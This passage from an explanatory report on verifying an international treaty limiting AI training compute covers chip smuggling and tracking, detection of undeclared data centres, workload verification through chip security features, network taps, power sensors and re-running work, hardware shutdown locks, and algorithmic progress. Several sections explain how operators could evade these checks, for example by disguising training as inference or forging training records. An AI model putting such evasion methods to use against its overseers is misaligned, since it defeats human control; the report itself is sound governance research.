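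A treaty might do better than these controls. China never agreed to them, and selling restricted chips is legal there. Under a treaty that China had signed, Chinese police would be looking for the same chips as American customs officers. But the smugglers so far have mostly been private traders, and a government that decided to cheat could use its own ports, companies and secrecy laws. The record is therefore a better guide to what private groups might get away with than to what a major power could hide. Even so, a well-resourced government lost track of something like 3 per cent of the world's stock, and 1 per cent would already be too much.

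### Renting chips from abroad

A company can also use chips that never enter its country. After the United States tightened its rules in October 2023, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, and Chinese companies rented computing time in the region's new data centres. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that this appeared to be legal at the time, but the Commerce Department now says it never was.

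The November 2026 rule requires suppliers to get a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that they know will provide a company from China, or any of about twenty other countries, with more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. Sites that share work count together towards that threshold. Data centres must find out who owns their customers, and suppliers must treat a customer's refusal to provide this information as a warning sign. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions the rule's legal basis, because the department used to advise that its export rules didn't cover computing services.

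A treaty register would have the same gap unless it recorded who uses the chips as well as where they are. The American threshold is also almost fifty times the sixteen chips that the MIRI draft allows outside monitored sites. A customer who rented 750 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in less than six weeks.

### Asking a chip where it is

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) compares two ways to confirm that a chip has stayed where its owner says it is. Inspectors can visit, count the chips and leave cameras behind. This needs no new technology and could start at once, but governments have to let foreigners into their data centres. Alternatively, the chip can report its own location over the internet, which is less intrusive.

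The remote method relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a question, and the chip signs its answer with its secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away but never closer. The weakness is that anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else, and Scher and Thiergart expect that chips will need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on the method.

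Some Nvidia customers already use a simpler system called Fleet Intelligence, software that runs on their servers and sends Nvidia data about the chips, including their location. On the two newest generations of chips, it can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). When Nvidia introduced the software, customers could decline it, and it could not turn off a chip in the wrong country, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. In November 2026, Nvidia made it compulsory for foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The software covers more than 100,000 processors, a small part of the world's stock. Nvidia has announced no penalties for customers who refuse it, according to TechRadar's *Buying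 Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

US law may soon go further. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require some way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. It would also require manufacturers to report credible signs of diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The bill had not yet become law.

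These measures would give a treaty only part of what it needs. They apply to exports, but most of the world's AI chips are in the United States, and China is unlikely to accept tracking that leaves those out. A location check accurate to a few hundred kilometres can show an export officer that a chip is in Malaysia and not in China, but not whether it is in a declared data centre or an undeclared one across town.

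### Looking for undeclared sites

Chips that a state has kept off the list still need electricity. One H100 draws 700 watts, and a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips alone, so 200,000 H100s would need about 280 megawatts. A site that size needs high-voltage lines and a large substation, which satellites can photograph, and it gives off a lot of heat, which thermal cameras can detect. Scher and colleagues note that burying the power lines would take a long time and that the digging would be visible to satellites. They also suggest that inspectors visit places like aluminium smelters and desalination plants, where a state could hide chips because the buildings already use a lot of power.

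Smaller sites are much harder to find. A thousand H100s need about 1.4 megawatts, no more than many ordinary factories, and sixteen need about 22 kilowatts. To find them, inspectors would depend on paperwork and what people tell them. Sales records from chip and server makers might show a delivery that matches no declared site. Even a secret government project probably bought its chips through ordinary suppliers at some point, although this is less likely for a country that makes its own.

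The other source is the people a large data centre needs, including researchers, electricians, cooling engineers and equipment dealers, any of whom might talk in an interview or to a foreign intelligence service. Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers to come forward because governments would sign such a treaty only if many people were already frightened of AI. Money may help too. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the Senate has passed a bill that would pay people who report illegal chip exports between 10 and 30 per cent of the resulting fines. But an engineer on a secret military project in an authoritarian state would take a far greater risk than an employee of an American exporter, and no share of a fine would compensate for that.

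No single method is reliable, so the case for detection depends on combining several. If five independent methods each had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a particular site in a given year, the chance that all five would fail that year would be 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. The chance that at least one would succeed would be about 83 per cent.

The 30 per cent figure is invented, and assuming that the methods are independent is generous. A site that keeps its workers quiet may also hide its purchases. Suppose that half of all secret sites are careless and each method has a 50 per cent chance of detecting them, but only a 10 per cent chance of detecting the careful half. The average for each method is still 30 per cent, but the combined chance falls to 69 per cent across all sites and 41 per cent for a careful one. If all five methods always succeeded or failed together, the combined chance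 would be 30 per cent, no better than one method alone. For comparison, Epoch AI's central assumption is that journalists and prosecutors have noticed about a quarter of chip smuggling.

Inspectors also have to find a site before its training run ends. An 83 per cent chance of detection over a year, spread evenly, is only 36 per cent over three months. The 200,000 chips lost in a 1 per cent error could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in just under five months, when the chance of discovery would be only about one half. Inspectors should do better than that against a site that large, because the builders would first have to gather the chips and connect the power, which could easily take a year. They would have much less warning of a small site. With 1,000 chips, a violator could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, and at the same rate of detection, inspectors would have about a 13 per cent chance of finding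 the site before the run ended.

### Many small sites

Developers are getting better at training one model across several data centres, which Scher and Thiergart give as a main reason for tracking chips instead of searching for suspicious buildings. A state could combine sites that are each too small for a large training run, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres, perhaps with 5,000 chips or fewer. The MIRI draft and the new American rule both count such linked sites as one, but someone still has to discover that they are linked.

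Spreading the work across many sites wastes computing time, because the sites must keep exchanging data over slow connections. It also requires more buildings and staff, and gives inspectors more sites to find. Suppose a state divides 200,000 chips among forty sites, and each small site has only a 5 per cent chance of discovery in a year. If those chances are independent, inspectors would have an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one site that year. One discovery wouldn't reveal the other thirty-nine, but the serial numbers on its chips could lead investigators to whoever bought the rest.

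## Can a data centre's work be checked without exposing its secrets?

Inspectors who have found a data centre still have to learn what its chips are computing. From outside, a forbidden training run looks much like heavy customer use. Inspectors could tell the two apart by reading everything on the machines, but this would expose customers' data and the AI company's code and weights, which are the most valuable things it owns. Few governments would show all of this to a rival.

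Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe in detail how inspectors might manage with less. Their study is a working paper from RAND, an American research institute, and draws on 18 interviews with specialists. Operators would first declare their large computing jobs. Inspectors would then try to answer four questions:

1. Did the declared work happen as the operator described it?
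2. Does that work follow the rules?
3. Did the same data centres do any other work?
4. Does the state have data centres that it hasn't declared?

Satellites, sales records and informants help with the fourth question, but answering the first three requires some view of the computing itself. A careful cheat will exploit whichever question inspectors are least able to answer. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of violations on three of the questions and 30 per cent on the other, their chance of catching that cheat is about 30 per cent.

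Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checking. Each is meant to answer all four questions by itself, so that the regime could survive if one failed. Three are technical: security features inside the AI chips, taps on the network cables, and analogue sensors, which measure physical quantities such as power. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying by national intelligence agencies.

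These layers of verification are designed to catch work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months at 40 per cent of their rated speed perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the MIRI draft's limit on training. So even if every layer worked as intended, a run somewhat above that limit might be too small to catch.

### Security features inside the chip

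Secure boot is a check a chip performs at startup. The chip loads its system software only if it carries a valid digital signature from an approved party, usually the manufacturer. The system software then controls what the chip does, so governments could require a version that records every job.

Confidential computing encrypts a job's data in memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Before anyone sends in data, the hardware issues an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which software has loaded. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works when an Intel processor and Nvidia's AI chips share a job. The Intel processor issues a statement about the software, and each Nvidia chip issues one about itself and releases its encryption keys only after both statements pass a check.

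Two rivals could use this to test a model together. The operator would supply the model, and the inspectors would supply secret questions. A program that both sides had read in advance would mark the answers and report only a pass or a fail. The UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety tests of this kind in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software.

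With these features, a chip could also sign a record of each job, showing for example that a certain model came from certain code and data. An operator might delete the record of a forbidden job. To reveal such deletions, the chip could keep a permanent count of the records it has made. Alternatively, each record could include the number of chip-hours the job took, so that a missing record would leave some of the month's chip-hours unaccounted for.

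All of this depends on a secret key inside the chip and on the companies that designed and made the chip. China would have to trust Nvidia's signature, and the United States Huawei's. *PAL*M* (2026), a system that produces signed statements about a model's properties on H100s, assumes Nvidia's hardware is trustworthy and does not consider physical attacks. Those assumptions are reasonable for a bank that rents computers from a cloud company, but a treaty has to account for a government that owns the building and can take the machines apart.

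Governments also can't easily look inside the chips. According to Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, nobody can examine the complete structure of a leading chip without destroying it. Baker and colleagues suggest destroying a random sample. Technicians would strip each chip layer by layer, scan the layers with an electron microscope and compare them with the manufacturer's disclosed design. No manufacturer has agreed to disclose a design for this purpose.

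These technologies have a poor security record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that researchers used software alone to extract the root secret behind the signing keys in one generation of AMD processors. That attack was on an ordinary processor, not an AI chip, but an AI job's attestation depends on both. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, lists several attacks presented at a leading security conference in 2025 and 2026, including one that its discoverers describe as low-cost.

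Hardware flaws usually can't be fixed once a chip leaves the factory, so correcting them can require expensive replacements. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. By the end of 2025, the world's AI computing power was equivalent to several times that many H100s.

### Taps on the network

A network tap copies the data passing along a cable. Because it is a separate device, the two governments could design it together, keep it simple and have it made on older production lines that both can inspect. They could also attach it to chips already running, which matters when millions of chips lack security features good enough for a treaty.

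Traffic between chips reveals a lot about a job. During training, chips usually process different batches of data and must keep exchanging the weight adjustments calculated from each batch. Scher and Thiergart explain that inference doesn't need this exchange because each customer's question is independent of the others. Taps can also capture the small programs that specify the chips' calculations, and inspectors could compare these with the code the operator declared.

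Taps would have to keep a random sample of the data because there is too much to store. A connection between servers can carry around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, and direct links between AI chips carry roughly ten times as much. The direct links are also the hardest to tap, since they use proprietary technology and fitting a tap would mean redesigning the equipment. Taps outside the server are easier to install but miss whatever passes between chips inside it.

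Encryption creates a conflict between two of the six layers. On Nvidia's newer systems, confidential computing encrypts the links between AI chips, so a tap there would record only unreadable data. Operators could share the keys with a device that both sides trust, or turn confidential computing off for ordinary work. Either choice would weaken the protection against theft.

Even if inspectors obtained all the traffic they wanted, unencrypted, they would still have to show that the chips ran the declared program *and nothing else*, which Baker and colleagues call an unsolved problem. This is harder than spotting a suspicious pattern because an operator could disguise a forbidden model as a harmless-looking stream of numbers.

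In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose monitoring only the cables between a cluster and the outside world. Taps on the cables would record a hash of all the data that passed, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the data changes. The operator would keep the data. An auditor would later pick some fingerprints and demand the matching data, which would go to a secure facility for checking. If the operator had altered the data, its fingerprint wouldn't match the recorded one.

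The idea is that a secret job does its owner little good if the results can't leave the data centre. An operator might try to smuggle results out in the timing of messages or in unused parts of their headers, so the design includes a gateway that erases such signals. The gateway uses passive parts to split the light in optical fibres, and the two sides generate random numbers together, so neither has to trust a processor supplied by the other. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for some months.

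The claim covers only results that leave through the tapped wires. Guards would still have to search everyone leaving the building for portable drives. A forbidden model could also do valuable research inside the building, and its owner would then need to get only the conclusions out, which a person could memorise.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

Compute accounting is closer to a financial audit. Inspectors estimate how much work the chips could have done, subtract the work the operator has declared and proved, and look at the remainder. In the simplest version, inspectors use power meters to measure how many hours each chip ran, then multiply those hours by the useful work an efficient operator would get from such a chip per hour.

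Take a site with 10,000 H100s that ran without a break for 30 days, which makes 7.2 million chip-hours. Suppose its operator declares permitted jobs that add up to 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and inspectors confirm that this work took place. They think the chips achieved about 40 per cent of their rated speed, but the true figure could be two percentage points higher or lower. (The numbers are invented.)

| Assumed share of rated speed | Work the chips could have done | Declared and confirmed | Remainder |
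|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 9.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 0.24 × 10²⁴ |
| 40% | 10.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 0.75 × 10²⁴ |
| 42% | 10.77 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.27 × 10²⁴ |

The remainder might be a quarter of the ban's limit on a training run, or it might exceed that limit. Baker and colleagues would have inspectors assume high efficiency, so that nobody can hide work by running the chips more efficiently than expected. But an operator who ran at 40 per cent efficiency and declared everything would then appear to be hiding about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors help such operators improve their efficiency, perhaps with compensation.

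At a site with 100,000 chips, the same uncertainty of two percentage points is about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a month, enough for five forbidden training runs. To rule out even one, inspectors would need to know the chips' output to within 1 per cent. That may be unrealistic, since Meta found that its chips' speed varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day while training Llama 3. Under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, however, an operator hiding work within the same margin would need about 16 years to reach the limit, so compute accounting suits the looser proposals much better than MIRI's.

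The efficiency estimate is hard to improve because an AI chip's useful output can be anywhere from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of its rated maximum, depending on the job. Inspectors could try to calculate the number of operations directly from the energy used, but chips also use energy to move data, and some training programs deliberately repeat calculations to save memory. A sensor on every chip would give better readings than one for a whole rack of servers, but would require making and installing millions of sensors.

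### Running the work again

An operator could falsify the account by declaring work that never happened, which would free up chips for other uses. Inspectors would therefore rerun parts of the declared work. For training, the operator would save snapshots of the model's weights along the way. Inspectors would pick random pairs of consecutive snapshots, repeat the training from the first and compare the result with the second. For inference, they would rerun a random sample of past queries on the declared model.

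Checking a small random sample of a training record can expose widespread fraud. If 5 per cent of the segments were false, checking 60 segments at random would find at least one false segment with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent. But someone might join the records of two genuine runs, so that only the segment at the join is false. If the record had 10,000 segments, 60 checks would have a 0.6 per cent chance of finding the false one. Baker and colleagues suggest also running tests that take less computation on every segment, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights.

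Even an honest operator's work may not repeat exactly, because computers round off numbers, and chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different answers. *DiFR* (2025) presents a way to check inference that allows for these differences. It compares an operator's output with that of a trusted copy of the model, using the same random choices. The method can detect when an operator has substituted a version of the model that is cheaper to run because it stores each number in only 4 bits. With 300 tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), it ranked the 4-bit model as more suspicious than the correct one more than 999 times in 1,000. A second version, which also records a compressed trace of the model's internal calculations, needed only two tokens.

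This matters because an operator who declared the full model but served customers with one that needed less computing power could use the remainder for something else. No result for training is comparably strong. Baker and colleagues point out that researchers have tested defences against false training records in only a few experiments, and that new kinds of forgery remain possible.

Inspectors would run the samples on a trusted cluster, a small group of machines that both sides secure. The inspectors would supply and operate the computers, so they could trust the results. The operator's government would control the room around them, including the wires, any radio signals and everyone who left, so it could limit what got out. If each test gave only a yes or no, inspectors running a thousand tests a day would need more than 20 million years to extract a one-terabyte model.

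That protects the weights better than it protects ideas. A valuable training trick might fit in a paragraph, and a determined questioner could learn something about it from relatively few answers. The two sides would have to agree on the questions or on a program that limits them. A fixed set of tests is easiest to agree on, but its designers must foresee every way of cheating. Human auditors could follow up on odd results, but this would expose more information to them. Baker and colleagues also consider AI auditors, whose memory the parties could erase afterwards, though someone would have to show that the auditors were reliable.

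A trusted cluster may also need the same kind of chips as the original work. American inspectors checking a Huawei data centre would then rely on Huawei's hardware inside their own cluster. They could instead ask the operator to convert the program to run on other chips, or they could imitate the Huawei chips in software, which one of the RAND interviewees thought would multiply the cost by about 10,000.

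Protecting customers' secrets is a separate difficulty, because inspectors can repeat inference only if someone has kept the questions, and some AI companies promise certain customers that they will keep nothing. Baker and colleagues suggest storing the data for only a few days, or letting large customers hold their own logs. This would cost around 0.01 per cent as much as the inference itself.

### Telling training from inference

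The MIRI draft limits training far more than inference, so a meter that could distinguish the two would be very useful to inspectors. The 2026 paper *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* shows that this is possible for a single chip. Researchers put a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier sorted the samples into training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The easiest sign of training to detect was the point in each step when the chip updates the model's weights.

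The researchers then tried to fool the classifier. They recorded 680 more samples using four ways of disguising training as inference, and tested an improved classifier on each disguise without having trained it on that one. It caught at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises but did worse on the fourth. An operator needs only one disguise that works, and a government could fund a search for new ones.

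An error rate of 3 per cent would mean about 3,000 wrong labels every five seconds at a site with 100,000 chips. Inspectors could average many readings, since a large training run occupies many chips for hours or days. Averaging helps less if the classifier mislabels the same unusual program every time.

Measuring a whole building's power use would take far fewer sensors. Training repeats the same steps, so its power use tends to rise and fall in a regular rhythm. Meta's training of Llama 3.1 caused sudden swings of tens of megawatts across the data centre. Scher and Thiergart warn that an operator could probably smooth out such swings with a small loss of performance. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a detector that tracks the rhythm as its speed drifts, and estimates how much the operator would lose by hiding it. The study's power readings come from a mathematical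 model, not a real site. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) considers a harder case, in which an operator declares that its chips are serving customers and hides episodes of training in between.

Recognising that a chip is training a model isn't enough to enforce a limit on training. A few seconds of power readings can't show whether the chip is working on a permitted run of 10²² FLOP or on a small piece of a forbidden one. Baker and colleagues therefore treat this kind of classification as a supplement to their six layers.

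### Models that learn while running

Training and inference are no longer separate activities when a model learns from its own work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, which is inference, and a program scores the attempts. Training then adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. A company could also keep training a model for as long as it serves customers.

Training a model on data it produces during training weakens one of the best defences against a false training record. Inspectors can normally require the training data to be in a random order, which stops a forger from arranging it to produce a chosen result. But nobody can shuffle data in advance if the model hasn't produced it yet. Baker and colleagues suggest exploring whether inspectors could examine how the model generated its data instead.

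Limits on post-training would also be hard to apply. If a site with 100,000 chips used 1 per cent of its computing to keep training a model while the model served customers, the model would reach MIRI's post-training limit in about three days. Inspectors would have to keep a running total of the computing used to train each model, and governments would have to decide whether ordinary products may learn while in use.

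A model might improve by saving notes for itself and reading them later. Its weights would stay the same, so the improvement would not count toward a FLOP limit on training or trigger a detector for weight updates.

### Chips that stop without permission

Most of the methods so far detect a violation only after it has happened. A monthly account of a 100,000-chip site might arrive weeks after a seven-hour training run had finished. To prevent the run, governments would need a device that stops the chips. The best-known design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG.

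*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a sealed case containing an AI chip and a second, simpler processor. Everything going into or out of the AI chip passes through this second processor, which can sign statements about the chip's work or, if governments choose, block work that breaks the rules. If sensors detect someone trying to open the case, the device erases its secret keys. Designers could also have it destroy the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses.

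The two components could come from different makers, so that no single company or country controls the whole device. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) recommends publishing the second processor's design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen units. Because the rules are in software, governments could change them as AI methods improve without replacing the hardware, but this makes control of the software updates extremely important.

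The case is hard to engineer because AI chips produce far more heat than ordinary processors, and it has to let that heat out without giving an attacker a way in. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), existing defences against tampering haven't been tested extensively on chips like these. Funding has been small. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, followed by an expected $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms more broadly.

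Licensing is a simpler kind of lock. A chip slows down or stops unless it regularly receives a new licence, which inspectors grant after checking its recent work. This would also limit chips at undeclared sites, because their licences would run out. Each licence would have to expire quickly, since a site with 100,000 chips could complete three forbidden runs in a day. A large site might therefore need a new licence every hour or two, or a licence for a fixed number of operations. The millions of chips already in use have no such lock.

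Somebody has to hold the key that signs the licences. Today the manufacturer normally controls the key for approving a chip's system software, but governments could cancel that key and give the authority to an inspecting body. If a single government held the licensing key, it could shut down a rival's data centres during a dispute, and so could anyone who stole the key. Baker and colleagues therefore favour requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

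The details of that rule matter because a licensed chip stops unless its licence is renewed. Suppose five parties hold keys. If renewal takes all five signatures, any one party can shut the chips down by refusing to sign. If it takes only two, a shutdown requires four refusals, and a key holder that violates the treaty needs just one ally to keep its chips running. Negotiators would have to weigh stopping violators quickly against protecting honest states from unjustified shutdowns.

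Baker and colleagues mention a milder alternative, in which the inspected state would issue licences from a small set of its own machines and inspectors would monitor all communication with them. The inspectors would know about every licence but couldn't refuse one, so they couldn't stop a run. In return, a suspicious government might accept the arrangement.

### How soon could this work?

Harack and colleagues, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, think that governments can't verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but that "a few years" of serious work would probably make it possible. Their estimate assumes some difficult conditions, including rapid algorithmic progress, secret military uses, and training spread across small sites with little loss of efficiency.

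The forecast depends on two pieces of infrastructure. One is a way for each data centre to commit to a record of its work that it can't alter later, using either confidential computing or special network equipment. The other is a neutral data centre, which both sides would build and guard together, where programs could examine those records without showing them to either side. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install off-chip devices in as little as several months, whereas new features inside chips would take several years to spread. But they acknowledge many unanswered questions about how difficult it would be to fit the network equipment on a large scale, how much it would cost and how long it would take.

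Baker and colleagues also published their list of unsolved problems in July 2025. The table lists the main problems beside the state of each technology.

| Technology | What exists | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot and confidential computing | Leading AI chips include versions of both | Proving that a chip matches its design; making it secure against a state |
| Signed workload records | Limited versions run on H100s | Recognising models and data that an operator has disguised |
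| Network taps | Designs and an early pilot | Tapping the fastest links; proving that no other work took place |
| Power sensors | Tests on single chips; simulated data centres | Predicting a job's efficiency and power use precisely |
| Re-running samples | Strong test results for inference | Ruling out forged training records |
| Trusted clusters | Proposals | Building one that rival states both accept |
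| FlexHEGs and licence locks | Designs and early research | Protecting hot, powerful chips from tampering |

The two reports are compatible, and Miles Brundage is an author of both. Harack and colleagues predict what a major effort could achieve, and Baker and colleagues list much of what that effort would have to include. The prediction is most convincing for equipment such as meters and optical taps, which engineers already know how to make. It is less convincing for the research problems in the right-hand column, because nobody can predict when researchers will find a way to prove that a cluster did no other work. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

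Some of that research has begun. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with the DiFR method on one rack of Nvidia H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, has fitted racks of H100 servers with measuring equipment for a government-funded team to attack. That team controls the test plan and publishes its failures and successes. Amodo's account comes from the projects' own developers and gives no results for either project.

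Baker and colleagues recommend finishing pilots like these, then inviting the best available attackers, including intelligence agencies, to try to defeat the equipment, and only then manufacturing it in quantity. Lucid's testers work in a research cluster whose owner wants them to succeed, whereas a treaty's equipment would have to survive for years in buildings owned by the government it is monitoring.

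## How long would compute limits hold as AI methods improve?

Even if inspectors could measure every training run perfectly, a fixed limit on FLOP would gradually stop working, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, though Epoch AI's *AI software progress* also counts better data and training techniques.

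Suppose that the compute needed to reach some fixed level of ability falls by the same factor every year. After t years, the compute needed is

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

where C₀ is the compute needed today and g is the yearly factor. Scher and colleagues use g = 3. Their draft leaves runs of up to 10²² FLOP unmonitored, a hundredth of the 10²⁴ at which the ban begins. An unmonitored run would therefore produce a model as good as today's 10²⁴ models once 3ᵗ reaches 100, which takes about 4.2 years.

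The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, which is also about a hundred times the ban's threshold. A legal run just under the threshold would catch up with today's largest runs in the same 4.2 years.

| Yearly factor (g) | 10²² run matches today's 10²⁴ | 10²² run matches today's 10²⁶ | 1 chip does the work of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 years | 8.4 years | 2.5 years |
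| 6 | 2.6 years | 5.1 years | 1.5 years |
| 16 | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 1 year |
| 60 | 1.1 years | 2.2 years | 8 months |

The last column shows how soon the sixteen-chip allowance would have to shrink to a single H100 to give the same protection as today.

None of this gives a date for superintelligence, because nobody knows its C₀. If superintelligence would take 10²⁸ FLOP with today's methods (an invented figure), a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough after 8.4 years at g = 3, or 3.3 years at g = 16. The formula also assumes that progress is smooth and that every ability will eventually take little compute. Either assumption could be wrong.

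### Why the estimates differ so much

The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues. They compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated how fast the pre-training compute (the compute for a model's first long training run) needed to predict text equally well fell over time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives their result as a halving every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. That uncertainty alone could change the 4.2 years in the table to anywhere from 2.5 to 8.

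*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this with two similar figures. One is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of a factor of about 4 a year. The other, about 3 a year, comes from the falling prices of openly available models after allowing for cheaper hardware. But *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about 6 a year for modern models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also checked directly by looking for models that matched an earlier model's ability with less training compute. The yearly factors ranged from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, but the paper calls this method "quite unreliable".

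*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025), by Aaron Scher, the first author of the treaty draft, gives the highest estimate. Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on an index that averages ten common tests. For each score, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with the least training compute so far, to measure how fast the minimum was falling. The median across scores was a factor of 16 a year, and an average that gave more weight to the scores he trusted most was about 60. His overall guess for the following year was 20, with an 80 per cent chance that the factor would be between 2 and 200. If the compute needed fell by a factor of 20 a year, the 4.2 years in the table would become about 18 months.

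The yearly factor for individual scores ranged from about 2 to about 30,000, and Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected in the comments that a method whose answers vary so widely can't be trusted. He also suspected that the result depended on two unusually wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Scher reran the analysis without them, which left the median at 16 and lowered the average to 44, and Shah withdrew that part of the objection. He still thought the method overestimates progress, because newer models are more likely to have trained on material resembling the tests and often do more of their reasoning at inference, which isn't included in training compute. But he agreed that 3 is too low, and his own forecast for one score implied a thirteenfold fall in a year.

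Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Ho and colleagues counted only pre-training, so they missed the gains developers have since made from post-training. Scher was also measuring *catch-up*, which is how quickly other developers can cheaply reproduce an ability that someone has already reached. Catch-up is faster than progress at the frontier, partly because a small model can be trained on a large one's answers, and partly because knowing that something is possible helps.

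Inspectors can use catch-up rates to estimate how soon a small hidden cluster could reproduce an existing model. A treaty must also prevent anyone from building the first superintelligence on limited compute. Catch-up rates are a poor guide to how soon that could happen, because there would be no superintelligence to copy. The lower estimates are more relevant, but no estimate directly measures progress in a world that has stopped building larger models.

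Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the yearly factor is several-fold, and possibly tenfold or more, and that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold. It also suggests that most of the gains may come from better data. A planner who assumed g = 3 would be near the bottom of the range of recent estimates.

### Would a ban on large runs slow the research?

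Some algorithms are better only at large scale, so researchers who can't run large experiments may never discover them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested this with experiments on older and newer methods. Ho and colleagues' rate implies a gain of about 22,000-fold over a decade, but the study could account for only about 3,360-fold. For small training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain may have been as little as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement the paper uses for comparison.

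Most of the gain came from two changes. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it trains on. The paper's figures imply that transformers alone gave a gain of about 350-fold at the scale of 2023. Everything else together gave about 10-fold in ten years, or 1.25 a year. At that rate, an unmonitored run would take 20 years to match today's 10²⁴ models. (These figures cover pre-training, so they leave out whatever post-training has added.)

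Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* works through a similar case, in which efficiency at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP doubles about every 13 months instead of every 8, and almost all of that gain again comes from the transformer. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reviewed earlier advances and found that the largest ones needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

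This is good evidence that a ban would slow progress, but it doesn't show that progress would stop. The draft's limits are far above the scales at which these studies found slow progress. A run of 10²² FLOP is ten thousand times larger than Forethought's example. The limits also apply to each run, not to total compute. At 40 per cent of its rated speed, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could finish more than 300 runs of that size a day. Without rules on research, every one could be an experiment in training methods. If better data is the main source of progress, developers could also use existing models to write and filter it, which is inference rather than training.

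The history also suggests that progress may come in jumps. A limit could look safe for years and then fail because of one discovery.

### Lowering the limits

Governments could lower the thresholds as methods improve. At g = 3, a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²¹ after five years, which is below the draft's current monitoring threshold. At g = 6, it would have to fall to about 10²⁰. The limit on unmonitored chips would also have to fall, reaching a single H100 within two and a half years, as the table's last column shows.

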